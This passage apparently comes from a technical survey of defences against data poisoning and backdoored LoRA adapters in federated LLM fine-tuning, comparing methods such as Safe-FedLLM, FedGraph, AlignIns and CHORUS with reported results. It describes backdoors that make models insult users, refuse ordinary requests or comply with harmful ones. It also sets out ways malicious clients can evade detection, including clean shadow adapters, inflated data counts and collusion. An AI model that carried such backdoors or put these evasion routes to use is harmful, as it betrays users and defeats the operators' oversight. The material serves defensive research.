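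Each client discards the pairs below the cut-off and trains on the highest-scoring ones first. It rescores the remaining data before moving on to harder examples, because a partly trained model separates good pairs from bad ones more clearly.

Du and colleagues tested this with 8,000 medical question-answer pairs at five clients, after corrupting half the pairs by swapping answers between questions. Ordinary federated training reached 68.1% accuracy, FedDQC reached 75.1%, and training on uncorrupted data reached 75.0%. In a comparison of scoring methods, selecting data by IRA raised the share of good pairs from 50% to 93%, and selecting by perplexity raised it to 88%. DataInf, which uses gradients to estimate each example's influence, left the share at 50%. Scoring took about 1% of the training time.

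This makes FedDQC good at finding answers that don't fit their questions, but poisoned answers usually do fit. The response in an unaligned pair does what the instruction asks, so it would probably score high, and FedDQC would train on it early. The odd-word pair contains the correct answer about yeast, and the added link would barely change its score. A short, generic refusal could have the opposite problem and score low, because it fits thousands of instructions. Du and colleagues didn't test harmful instructions or backdoors, so a federation shouldn't rely on the method for security without running those tests first.

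### Safety classifiers on the client

Clients can screen for openly harmful pairs by running a safety classifier that the server sends them. Noh and Baek (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 in this role in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*. They gave 20 clients 1,000 pairs each from SQuARe, a collection of sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable responses. Pairs with unacceptable responses made up 30% of the data.

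Without further training, the classifier found 0.5% of the unacceptable responses. One likely reason is that these responses include biased or controversial statements, while the classifier is designed mainly to detect dangerous content. After the researchers trained it on 20,000 labelled responses from the same collection, it found 73.7% of the unacceptable responses, but 43% of the responses it flagged were acceptable. These figures imply that the filter removed about a quarter of the acceptable responses and lowered the unacceptable share from 30% to roughly 13%.

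The safety rate on AdvBench rose from 72.5% to 81.2%, still well below the model's 99.6% before federated training. Retraining the shared model on its own corrected answers, without any filter, raised the rate to 96.2%. The filter processed about 1,000 pairs a minute on a data-centre GPU, which is fast enough for a hospital, but a phone couldn't match that speed.

*FedDetox* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a 25-million-parameter classifier, small enough for phones, to imitate Llama Guard 3, which is about 300 times larger. Clients train on preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse response to the same prompt. The classifier checks only the prompt. If it flags the prompt, the client makes a standard refusal the preferred response and the original response the rejected one.

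The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ten clients, and data in which 40% of the prompts were harmful. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench.

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None, original model | 10.8% |
| Federated training, no filter | 30.8% |
| Flagged examples discarded | 25.6% |
| Flagged examples replaced with refusals | 14.0% |

Discarding the flagged examples removed only about a quarter of the damage. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model needs explicit examples of what to refuse, and that removing harmful data doesn't provide them. The classifier may also have missed many harmful prompts, but Zhu and colleagues don't report its recall, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Replacement also helps when a classifier mistakenly flags a refusal, as sometimes happens. The pair about the neighbour's bank password would lose its advice on recognising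 scams, but it would still teach the model to refuse. The trained model answered 94.4% of safe prompts that sound dangerous, slightly more than the original model.

Neither classifier is likely to help with harmless-looking examples, which, as Zhang and colleagues note, such filters miss. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar problem with attacks meant to make a model leak its training data. In its tests, three detectors of unusual text and a language-model judge screened 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 normal ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

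### When a client doesn't cooperate

A malicious client can skip any of these checks. With FedDQC and the safety classifiers, the server receives nothing that shows whether a client used them. ProtegoFed requires clients to send the server a centroid, but a malicious client can compute one from clean data and then train on poisoned data.

Zhao and colleagues tested a more aggressive attack, in which up to 40% of the clients colluded. The malicious clients sent centroids of poisoned examples to mislead the others, kept all their own poisoned examples and uploaded backdoored updates. The honest clients still found at least 99.49% of their poisoned examples. But with 40% of the clients malicious, the attack success rate in the shared model was 40.29%, because ProtegoFed doesn't defend against malicious updates. Adding FreqFed at the server reduced the rate to zero.

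The two defences work well together because ProtegoFed cleans the honest clients' data, which makes the malicious updates stand out. FreqFed still needs the honest clients to be similar and in the majority, and in this test their data came from one source and was divided evenly. If clients held data on different subjects, colluding clients might control the global centroid without a majority. For example, if eight clients held medical data, eight held mathematics data and nine were malicious, the malicious centroids could form the largest group.

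## Identifying malicious clients from their adapter updates

A malicious client can ignore any screening of its own data, but it still has to send the server an adapter. Two methods from 2026 extract more information from these uploads than robust aggregation rules such as Krum, which mostly miss harmful instruction data. Safe-FedLLM, by Tao and colleagues, scores each update with a classifier trained on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. FedGraph, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, uses no labels and looks for groups of clients whose updates are too similar.

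### A classifier trained on simulated attacks

Safe-FedLLM builds on the plot in which honest and malicious updates to the first layer's $B$ matrices formed separate groups. Its classifier, called a probe, is ready before the federation starts. The operator of the server prepares it in three steps:

1. Simulate a federation in which half the clients hold harmful pairs, using the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of local steps as the real one. Collect the updates from the first ten rounds and label each as honest or malicious.
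2. For each update, take the change in every $B$ matrix of the first layer since local training began. Join these numbers into one list $x$ and divide it by its length, which gives $\tilde x = x/\lVert x\rVert$.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the labelled lists:

$$s = \sigma(a\cdot\tilde x + c), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The score $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that an update is malicious. The program flags an update if $s$ is at least 0.8. For example, if $a\cdot\tilde x + c$ equals 1, the score is 0.73 and the update passes. If it equals 2, the score is 0.88 and the program flags the update. The fitted numbers $a$ and $c$ stay fixed during the real training.

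Dividing by the length makes the score depend only on the update's direction, so a client can't change its score by scaling its whole update. The probe also uses very little of the adapter. The Llama 3.1-8B adapters in the experiments had 3.41 million numbers, which matches rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices in each of 32 layers. If they were set up that way, the probe used 40,960 numbers, or 1.2% of the total.

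### Why a classifier can find what similarity misses

Ye and colleagues' similarity map showed no blocks separating honest from malicious clients. The probe can still work because labelled examples let it find a direction that separates the two groups. Differences in topic hide this direction when a server compares whole updates.

The large number of dimensions also helps. If an honest update scaled to unit length pointed in a random direction in 40,960 dimensions, its component along the separating direction would typically be about $1/\sqrt{40{,}960}$, or 0.005. A component of 0.2 in every malicious update would be forty times larger. Real updates vary much more along some directions than others, so the true margin is probably far narrower.

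The probe needs a source of labelled examples, and it will find whatever direction separates them, even if that direction has nothing to do with harm.

### Turning scores into weights

Safe-FedLLM normally keeps a suspect in the average but reduces its influence. Each client gets a security factor $w_k$ between 0 and 1, and the server multiplies the client's example count by it:

$$P^{t+1} = P^t + \sum_k \frac{n_k w_k}{\sum_j n_j w_j}\left(P_k^t - P^t\right).$$

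The sums cover the clients in the current round. If all the factors are equal, this is ordinary federated averaging. Tao and colleagues tested three ways of setting the factor.

The client version scores the finished update, converts the score to a factor with a fixed curve, and averages that factor over the rounds in which the client has taken part. The curve is lenient because even the worst possible score, 1, gives a factor of 0.13, compared with 0.99 for a score of 0. Among three clients with equal data, a suspect with a score of 1 therefore still contributes about 6% of the average.

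The step version scores the update after each local training step. It keeps running counts of each client's clean steps, $\alpha$, and flagged steps, $\beta$. In each round the client joins, the program multiplies both counts by 0.95, adds the new steps, and sets the client's factor to $w=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If both counts start at zero, a client with three flagged steps out of ten in its first round gets a factor of 0.70.

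The shadow version is much stricter. The client trains a second adapter alongside the real one, only so that the probe can score it, and this shadow adapter never enters the shared model. If $\rho$ is the share of its steps that the probe flags, then

$$w = (1-\rho)^7 .$$

If 30% of a client's steps are flagged, its factor is $0.7^7=0.082$. Among three clients with equal data, if the other two have a factor of 1, the suspect's share of the average falls from 33% to $0.082/2.082$, or about 4%. False alarms also penalize honest clients heavily, since one flagged step out of ten cuts a client's factor to 0.48.

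All three versions depend on clients reporting their example counts honestly. A suspect with a factor of 0.082 could regain its full weight by reporting about twelve times as much data as it has, so the server needs to cap or check the counts.

Dividing by the total also causes a problem when every factor is low. If all three clients in a round had a factor of 0.01, each would get a third of the weight in the average, as if none were suspected. The server therefore skips the round, leaving the shared model unchanged, whenever the average factor is below 0.2. With two malicious clients at 0 and one honest client at 1, the average is 0.33, so the server goes ahead with the round and uses only the honest client's update, which a rule that needs an honest majority could not do.

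### How well Safe-FedLLM works

The main tests repeat the attack that defeated the older rules, with three malicious clients out of ten and 100 rounds of training. The table gives the MD-Judge safety rate, in per cent, when the malicious clients held BeaverTails pairs. "Best older rule" is the highest score among the robust rules that Tao and colleagues tried on that model.

| Training | Llama 3.1, LMSYS-Chat | Llama 3.1, WildChat | Qwen 2.5, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen 2.5, WildChat |
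|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 75.77 | 53.85 | 96.15 | 95.00 |
| Plain averaging | 14.81 | 7.88 | 44.23 | 37.69 |
| Best older rule | 20.58 | 7.69 | 60.96 | 60.96 |
| Safe-FedLLM, step | 76.35 | 52.50 | 58.46 | 72.12 |
| Safe-FedLLM, client | 65.96 | 54.81 | 56.73 | 75.77 |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow | 77.12 | 51.35 | 96.92 | 95.96 |

On Llama, all three versions recovered most or all of the lost safety. On Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, the step and client versions did slightly worse than FoolsGold, and only the shadow version restored safety to its no-attack level.

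The shadow version also remained effective as the number of malicious clients grew. These are its safety rates on Llama, again with BeaverTails as the harmful data.

| Malicious clients | LMSYS-Chat, plain averaging | LMSYS-Chat, shadow | WildChat, plain averaging | WildChat, shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20.77 | 77.31 | 10.58 | 46.92 |
| 3 of 10 | 14.81 | 77.12 | 7.88 | 51.35 |
| 4 of 10 | 7.31 | 75.00 | 6.54 | 50.96 |
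| 5 of 10 | 7.69 | 75.38 | 5.00 | 41.54 |

The probe flagged 99.35% of the malicious steps in the WildChat test and no honest ones, so poor detection doesn't explain the drop to 41.54%. With half the clients suppressed, the model learned from five honest clients instead of seven or eight, and it may have had too few refusals to learn from. A run with the same five clients and no attackers would show whether this caused the drop.

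With three malicious clients and LMSYS-Chat, the client version of Safe-FedLLM flagged every malicious upload and 7.5% of honest ones. The step version flagged 98% of malicious steps and 4.75% of honest ones, and the shadow version made no mistakes. These percentages come from small samples. They match the counts for 60 uploads, the number three clients send over 20 rounds, so the 7.5% is probably 3 of 40 honest uploads. Every published test had at least two malicious clients, so the drawbacks of using Safe-FedLLM when every client is honest are unknown.

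The defence had little effect on helpfulness in most tests, although the step version scored 3.02 with WildChat, compared with 4.17 for plain averaging without an attack. Training took five minutes longer than the usual two hours and 35 minutes. The shadow version doubled GPU memory use from 20.62 to 41.24 GB, which some clients won't have.

### Harm, or just the source of the data?

The simulated clients used to train the probe drew on the same two honest and two harmful datasets as the test clients. Tao and colleagues removed overlapping examples, so the probe's training included none of the exact pairs used in the tests. But besides being harmful, BeaverTails differs from chat logs in the typical subjects and phrasing of its questions and in the length and format of its answers.

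A probe could therefore score well by recognising BeaverTails. This is an inference from the design, and no published experiment with Safe-FedLLM tests it. If the inference is right, the probe would miss harmful answers written in the style of ordinary chat, and might also flag a hospital whose clinical notes look nothing like LMSYS-Chat.

One check would be to train the probe with BeaverTails as the only harmful source and test it on harmful pairs from another source. Another would be to test the probe on a client trained only on BeaverTails answers that annotators labelled safe. That client's data has the same source but no harmful content, so if the probe flags it, the probe is detecting the source.

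The closest existing evidence comes from *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), a different kind of classifier. Its dataset contains 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters of the kind people share on public websites. For each adapter, it computes the full correction $BA$ for selected attention matrices, stacks the corrections from all layers, and feeds them to a small neural network. The product $BA$ is a better guide to an adapter's effect than the raw numbers in $A$ and $B$.

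Detection accuracy was between 98% and 100% when the training and test adapters contained the same kind of backdoor. In the tests on AG News, a dataset of news items sorted by topic, both the clean and backdoored adapters were trained on that dataset, and only 5% of the backdoored adapters' data were poisoned. A difference in data source can't explain the accuracy in those tests, so adapter weights can contain evidence of the backdoor itself.

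However, the classifier often failed on new kinds of backdoor. The table shows its percentage accuracy on AG News adapters, where guessing would score 50%.

| Trigger in test adapters | Trained on inserted sentence | Trained on rare words | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98.33 | 50.00 | 61.33 | 50.00 |
| Rare words | 54.33 | 100.00 | 56.67 | 50.00 |
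| Sentence structure | 54.33 | 50.00 | 99.33 | 50.00 |
| Biblical style | 64.33 | 50.00 | 95.33 | 100.00 |

Some of these failures come from the classifier's fixed threshold. The classifier trained on inserted sentences was only 64.33% accurate on the biblical style, but a randomly chosen backdoored adapter still had a 96.5% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A server could use such scores to rank its clients even where a fixed threshold would fail.

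Variety in the training data helped more. Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of backdoor at once, using a loss that pulls examples of the same class together, and averaged the parameters of three such classifiers. Accuracy on the fourth kind rose to 90–95%. An operator training a probe for a federation should probably do the same and include harmful and honest data from many sources.

Simpler features have also worked on finished adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used statistics on the size of $BA$ to perfectly separate one set of clean and backdoored adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation for Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters using the shape and direction of the updates, but leaves testing under stronger data shifts to future work. Size is a risky signal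 in a federation because an honest client with unusual data or more training steps will also send a larger update.

More generally, an attacker who knows that a server inspects updates can adapt to the inspection and weaken it.

### Shared seeds, new models and drift

Tao and colleagues list three limits of the probe. The first is that clients must start from the same random adapter as the simulation that trained it. The reason lies in how LoRA works. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix $W$, then the gradient for $B$ is

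$$\nabla_B\mathcal{L} = s\,G A^{\top},$$

where $s$ is now LoRA's scaling constant. The change in $B$ therefore depends on the random values in $A$ as well as on the data. Take a layer with one output, two inputs, a rank of 1, $s=1$ and $G=(2,1)$. If $A=(1,0)$, the gradient for $B$ is 2. If $A=(-1,0)$, it is −2. The data are identical, but the update points the opposite way, and a probe trained with one $A$ would misread updates made with the other.

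In the protocol described earlier, the server sends out the starting adapter, so its operator can start the simulation from the same one. That won't work if clients initialise their own adapters. If the federation continues from an adapter it trained last year, the operator would presumably have to rerun the simulation from that adapter.

A probe trained for one base model may also work poorly on another, because different models produce different update patterns even with identical data. PEFTGuard needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of its input change. A federation that upgrades its model therefore has to run another simulated federation, including harmful training data, to train a new detector.

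Updates also drift during training because the shared model changes and the learning rate falls, so later updates look less like those from the simulation's first ten rounds. In the tests, the share of flags that were correct fell steadily for both the step and client versions. The remedy was to freeze the security factors at their round-20 values for the remaining 80 rounds.

Freezing the factors assumes that a client's early behaviour predicts its later behaviour. If an intruder compromised an organisation's systems in round 30, the organisation would keep the good factor it had already earned. The approach also requires every client to participate early. When each round draws three clients from ten, a given client has less than a 0.1% chance of missing all of the first 20 rounds, but most phones in a large cross-device federation would miss them all and have no factor to freeze.

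*FedLNS* (2026) describes a reference that is updated during training. The server compares each client's changes to the model's normalisation layers, which rescale activations between other layers, with the latest changes from clients it has seen before. Ordinary adapter training freezes those layers, so the server would have nothing to compare in a federation that exchanges only $A$ and $B$.

The shadow version instead handles drift with a second adapter that is independent of the shared model and keeps a constant learning rate, so that adapter's updates should look much the same in round 90 as in round 1.

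### Evidence that the suspect supplies

The strongest version of Safe-FedLLM is the easiest to evade because clients train the shadow adapter themselves. In the experiments, malicious clients followed the protocol and trained their shadow adapters on their harmful data. A malicious client could instead train the shadow adapter on clean data and the real one on harmful data, and the server would find no sign of harmful training in the shadow adapter. The step version has a milder form of this weakness because it relies on clients to report intermediate steps, when they normally upload only the finished adapter.

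Only the client version scores what the server is about to merge, so its results with BeaverTails and LMSYS-Chat, 65.96% on Llama and 56.73% on Qwen, are the relevant ones against a hostile operator. The shadow version's results, 77.12% on Llama and 96.92% on Qwen, are a fair guide for an honest client with poisoned data, since such a client will run the protocol as written. The server can't use the probe to distinguish between these two kinds of client.

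### Clients that agree too much

FedGraph needs no labelled updates, no simulation and no extra work from clients. It relies on the idea that honest clients have different data and so pull the model in different directions, while malicious clients with the same backdoor pull it the same way. The method has three steps:

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between every two updates and links two clients if it exceeds 0.8. The result is a graph with clients as points.
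2. The server describes each client's place in the graph with three numbers. Degree is how many links the client has. Betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Closeness is higher when the client is a short distance from the others.
3. HDBSCAN, the density-based clustering method that ProtegoFed also uses, groups clients by these three numbers. The smallest group it may form is just over half of all clients, or six out of ten. Clients outside the group get zero weight.

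In an example round from Chen and colleagues, each of four malicious clients was linked to the other three, and six honest clients had no links. The numbers were about (3, 0, 0.34) for each malicious client and (0, 0, 0) for every honest client.

The honest updates in that round were scattered, so they would have been hard to group by clustering the updates directly. But none of the six clients had any neighbours in the graph, so they all had the same position in it, which let HDBSCAN group them. When HDBSCAN clustered compressed updates without the graph, between 25% and 78% of attacks still succeeded.

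Their other example fits the idea of excessive agreement less well. In it, each honest client was linked to the other five, with values of about (5, 0, 0.65), while the malicious clients again had three links each. Both groups agreed among themselves, and Chen and colleagues describe the honest one as "dense and coherent". FedGraph excluded the right clients because they formed the smaller group. The method needs an honest majority whose members have similar positions in the graph, and malicious clients whose positions differ from theirs.

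The role of betweenness is also unclear. It was zero for every client in both examples, yet removing it lowered the share of malicious clients caught by 11 points, more than removing either of the other numbers did. It presumably matters in rounds where the graph is less tidy.

### What FedGraph caught and what it stopped

The experiments used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and all ten took part in every round. Half of each malicious client's data was poisoned. Chen and colleagues report an average "detection accuracy" of 95.5% and a false positive rate of 2.33%. Their table shows that the 95.5% is recall, the share of malicious uploads that FedGraph excluded. Both figures come from one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, and one task, in which the trigger makes the model insult the user.

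On the same task, FreqFed caught between 1% and 45% of malicious uploads and wrongly excluded between 42% and 62% of honest ones. Zhao and colleagues had stopped colluding clients completely by combining FreqFed with ProtegoFed, but their honest clients held evenly divided data from one source. FreqFed keeps the largest cluster it finds, and on this task the four malicious clients may often have been the most compact group.

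The next table shows how often, in per cent, Llama 2-7B-Chat produced the attacker's intended behaviour with and without the trigger. The ranges cover five kinds of trigger.

| Intended behaviour | Plain averaging, no trigger | Plain averaging, trigger | FedGraph, no trigger | FedGraph, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult the user | 0–3 | 44–92 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse an ordinary request | 0–1 | 40–91 | 0 | 0–18 |
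| Comply with a harmful request | 40–47 | 43–57 | 0–1 | 1–21 |
| Give the wrong sentiment label | 37–51 | 67–74 | 34–45 | 37–46 |

Insults and refusals rarely appeared without the trigger, as expected of a backdoor. But under plain averaging, the model complied with harmful requests almost as often without the trigger as with it, so the malicious clients had weakened its refusals for all users.

In the last row, the trigger made almost no difference once FedGraph was running, so the remaining 37% to 46% doesn't mean that FedGraph failed. It is probably how often the model gives that label without the trigger, since the task has only two labels.

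The paper's abstract reports attack success consistently below 10%, but these results contradict that even without the last row. With a trigger that mentions the current year, the model still complied with 21% of harmful requests and refused 15% of ordinary ones. A third model, Mistral-7B, complied with 18% of harmful requests with that trigger and 14% without it.

FedGraph restored refusals in these tests, but it may not do so against the attack that defeated Krum. Here, the honest clients' data paired harmful requests with refusals and the malicious clients' data paired similar requests with compliance, so the two groups taught opposite responses, as in the classic attack on image classifiers. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the honest clients' data consisted of ordinary chats, few of which would have contradicted the harmful pairs so directly, and nobody has tested FedGraph on that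 mixture.

FedGraph's effect on normal performance is hard to judge. Perplexity (lower is better) was 255,749 under plain averaging and 353 under FedGraph. A working language model usually scores in the tens or lower, so either the trained models were badly damaged or the measurement was wrong.

### When agreement misleads

When only one client out of ten was malicious, it had no accomplices whose updates could agree with its own, and FedGraph's recall fell to between 30% and 40%. FedGraph also wrongly excluded 8% to 14% of honest uploads. But a lone attacker was weak, and its success rate under plain averaging was zero for three kinds of trigger and at most 37% for the other two. The result was more worrying with three malicious clients and the trigger that mentions the year. FedGraph caught only 17% of their uploads, and the attack succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more often than without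 a defence.

Splitting the data unevenly among clients had less effect than one might expect. In the most uneven split, average recall was 85% and the false positive rate was 5%, and no attack succeeded more than 1% of the time. But the researchers divided the data by text length, so the clients' data differed less than a hospital's and a bank's would.

Real organisations can send similar updates for innocent reasons. Suppose four children's hospitals join a federation with six companies that have nothing in common. The hospitals' updates may well be similar enough to link them, while the companies have no links. As in the first example, FedGraph would then exclude the hospitals. A server could reduce this risk by checking whether a suspicious group shares an obvious subject before excluding it, but it would need to know something about each client's data.

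### Comparing each client with the majority

AlignIns, a method that Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, tested mainly on image classifiers, also works without labels. They accept that malicious updates are statistically similar to honest ones overall, and look for finer differences using two measures:

- the cosine similarity between a client's update and the current shared model
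- the share of the update's largest numbers whose sign matches the sign that most clients have at the same position

The sign check uses the largest 30% of the numbers, because the signs of tiny changes are mostly noise. If ten numbers qualify and seven match the majority, the client scores 0.7. For each measure, the server then computes

$$z_i = \frac{x_i-\text{median}(x)}{\text{standard deviation}(x)}$$

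and removes any client with a $z_i$ above 1 or below −1. Finally, it shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median length.

With twenty clients, four of them malicious, AlignIns cut the average backdoor success rate on a standard image dataset from 61.68% to 2.21%. When the images were unevenly divided, one attack succeeded 47.04% of the time against the two measures alone, but only 1.70% of the time once the limit on length was added. A cut-off of one standard deviation is also severe, because if honest clients' values follow a bell curve, about a third of those clients fall outside it on each measure, even with no attacker.

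*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) tests AlignIns on language-model adapters. In its experiments, sixteen participants each exchange adapters with three neighbours, without a server. One attacker trains a backdoor that makes the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. Across two models and two datasets, AlignIns caught 75.0% to 96.8% of the attacker's adapters but also rejected 34.3% to 37.3% of honest ones.

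Most of those false positives come from how Biswas and colleagues adapted the method. Each participant rejects one neighbour's adapter per round, and twelve of the fifteen honest participants aren't neighbours of the attacker. Those twelve always reject an honest adapter, so honest participants reject at least 12 of the 42 adapters they receive from each other, or 29%. The adaptation doesn't explain the missed attacks. In the setting with the lowest recall, the attacker's neighbours refused an average of 23% of triggered requests, compared with 48% without a defence and under 2% when they rejected all of the attacker's adapters.

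## Testing a client's adapter by prompting it

A server can test a single client's adapter by attaching it to the base model, prompting the combined model and judging the answers. This measures what the adapter does, so the server doesn't have to know how the weights of malicious updates differ from those of honest ones. However, it does need prompts that bring out the bad behaviour.

### Sending harmful prompts

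To check for a loss of refusals, the server can send AdvBench's 520 harmful requests to each client's model and use MD-Judge to count the safe answers. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues and Tao and colleagues, three clients trained in each of 100 rounds, so testing every upload would take

$$3 \times 100 \times 520 = 156{,}000$$

generated answers, and the classifier would have to read every one. The clients in the experiments by Ye and colleagues processed only 48,000 training examples in the whole run (three clients, ten steps of 16 examples, 100 rounds), so the testing would probably cost more than the training.

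Using 50 prompts per upload cuts the total to 15,000 answers, but a client whose true safety rate is 60% could easily score seven points too high or too low by chance. The full test is hardly feasible in a cross-device federation. With 6,500 devices per round, as in Google's training of its Japanese keyboard model, it would take about 3.4 million answers each round.

The result also depends on when the server runs the test. Every client starts from the shared adapter, so if earlier attacks have made the shared model comply with most harmful requests, honest uploads will fail too. The server should therefore score the shared adapter first and then measure how far each client moved that score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared model answers 60% of requests safely, an honest upload 57% and a malicious one 45%. Changes of −3 and −15 points are easy to tell apart. But once the shared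 model has fallen to 15%, both changes may be close to zero. Both groups of researchers scored shared models, not individual uploads, so the real gap is unknown.

### Honest clients that fail the test

Ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals enough to make an honest client look malicious. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for seven safety-trained chat models on five harmless datasets, using three random seeds for each combination and only 1,600 examples per run. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

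| Dataset | Runs that weakened refusals | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca, programming | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K, mathematics problems | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, except in one model |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

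In the worst case, harmless training raised a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 24.3% to 91.7%. Results from runs that varied only in their random seed differed by up to 26 points. With this kind of data, no fixed pass mark would reliably separate malicious clients from honest ones.

A server can't simply exempt clients with narrow, technical data either. Llama 3.1-8B kept its refusals after training on GSM8K in these experiments, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model and dataset. Different training settings may explain the disagreement.

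Cao and colleagues also found a signal that could reduce the computation the test needs. For each original model, they trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The classifier worked as well as before on activations from the end of the request in all 138 versions, including some trained without adapters. At the last token before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank, especially in models that complied more often. In the models with weakened refusals, a median of 38% of the original gap remained.

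A server could measure that gap by processing each prompt once, without generating an answer. But this method would still measure the same loss of refusals, and it would flag honest clients too, because the models that showed the gap had all been trained on harmless data.

### When the trigger is unknown

A client whose adapter has a backdoor can pass both versions of the test unless the server happens to include the trigger in a prompt. Guessing the trigger quickly becomes impractical as it gets longer. Trying every word in a 10,000-word list takes 10,000 answers per adapter, and trying every ordered pair takes 100 million.

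Some detectors try to reconstruct the trigger from fragments that a backdoored model leaks into its ordinary output. Biswas and colleagues tested this idea on an adapter trained to make reconstruction easy, with a long trigger in 30% of the training examples. The backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of generated text.

A defender can also try a small set of plausible triggers and hope that one is close enough to the real trigger to work. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle did this with adapters that classify prompts as attacks or harmless. Citing a particular RFC, a type of internet standards document, made the adapter label an attack as harmless. After enough poisoned examples, almost any RFC citation worked, but citations of other standards mostly didn't.

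The test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known attacks and records the share $r_p$ that the adapter then labels as harmless. It flags an adapter if the average of these shares is unusually high, or if one phrase stands out:

$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \text{mean}_p\, r_p .$$

The gap was about 0.02 for a clean adapter and 0.70 for one trained with 25 poisoned examples. With RFC citations among the phrases, the test caught all 30 poisoned adapters and flagged none of the four clean ones. Without the RFC citations, it still caught 25 or 26 poisoned adapters, depending on the measure, because citations of other standards had a weak effect.

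A second trigger, which imitated an administrator's authorisation, had no such neighbours. When Lelle removed every phrase resembling it, the gap was 0.019 to 0.031 for three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so it could not tell them apart. The average flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was on the threshold. The test was also easier than it would be for instruction tuning, because a two-label classifier can go wrong in only one way on a known attack, whereas a backdoored assistant could produce almost any output.

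### Demonstrating a new trigger

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests for a backdoor without guessing its trigger. It relies on the finding that a backdoored model picks up another backdoor unusually easily from examples in its prompt alone. The tester invents a trigger, shows the model in the prompt what to do when it appears, and counts how often the model copies that behaviour.

Biswas and colleagues turned this into a test of other participants' adapters, as part of a defence called CHORUS. They designed CHORUS for the same federation without a server in which they tested AlignIns. The attacker's backdoor in that setting makes the model refuse requests that contain a trigger.

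A participant that receives an adapter first chooses a random word, such as "Placid", as its own test trigger. It then writes prompts that each contain three worked examples and a final request. In one of the paper's prompts, the first two examples are requests for a famous landmark and a question to ask a friend, each followed by a normal answer. The third is a request for "a Placid type of flower used in bouquets", followed by a refusal. The final request is "Name a Placid book title."

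A clean adapter usually names a book, while a backdoored one often copies the refusal. The participant repeats this with 30 prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them, a threshold from ICLScan. The choice of trigger word matters little. In a first-round test with uneven data, five unusual words gave refusal rates of 43% to 53% for the attacker's adapter and 10% to 20% for an honest participant's. Even with "the" as the trigger, the attacker's adapter refused 30% of prompts and the honest participant's refused 3%.

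One tester can still get an unlucky result, so everyone who received the same adapter shares the refusal rate they measured, and they reject the adapter if more than half of the rates are above 25%. Voting also limits the effect of false reports. If two honest receivers measure 8% and 10% and a malicious one reports 100%, the average is 39%, and using it would lead them to reject an honest sender's adapter. A vote accepts the adapter because only one of the three rates is above 25%.

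The probe becomes weaker as training continues. The attacker's average refusal rate peaked at 93.3% in round 3 and fell to 46.7% by round 24, when some receivers measured less than 25%. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, arguing that a new example in the prompt changes the adapter's behaviour less once the adapter has firmly linked its own trigger to the refusal.

### Looking for a memorised answer

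CHORUS's second test uses that memorisation as evidence. It tries to recover the exact refusal the attacker trained the adapter to give, then checks whether the adapter has memorised it unusually well. Both parts reuse the flower prompt with a different third example.

| Purpose | Third example's request | Third example's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for copied refusals | Asks for a "Placid" flower | A refusal |
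| Recover candidate strings | Asks for a "Placid" flower | A generic offer of help |
| Measure a string's probability after showing it | Asks for a "Placid" flower | The candidate string |
| Measure its probability without showing it | Asks for a flower | A normal answer about roses |

The prompts in the recovery step do not teach the model to refuse, so any refusal must come from the adapter or the base model. Each round, the participant generates answers to five of these prompts with beam search, which keeps the 16 most likely partial answers at each step. It then looks for word sequences that recur over the last ten rounds. In a separate comparison, beam search recovered the attacker's refusal from 51.6% of prompts, and random sampling from 13.5%. Receivers pool their candidates and test the three most frequent and the longest.

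For a string $y$ and an adapter $\theta$, let $\ell_\theta(y)$ be the average log-probability per token of $y$ as the answer to the final request. The string's movability is how much this rises when the prompt includes $y$ as an example, averaged over 30 prompts:

$$\Delta(\theta,y)=\text{mean}\left[\ell_\theta(y\mid\text{shown})-\ell_\theta(y\mid\text{not shown})\right].$$

Showing an unfamiliar sentence makes it much more likely. Showing a memorised one has little effect because it was already likely. The receiver measures the same string with its own adapter and rejects the sender if

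$$\frac{\Delta(\theta_{\text{sender}},y)}{\Delta(\theta_{\text{receiver}},y)}<0.1 .$$

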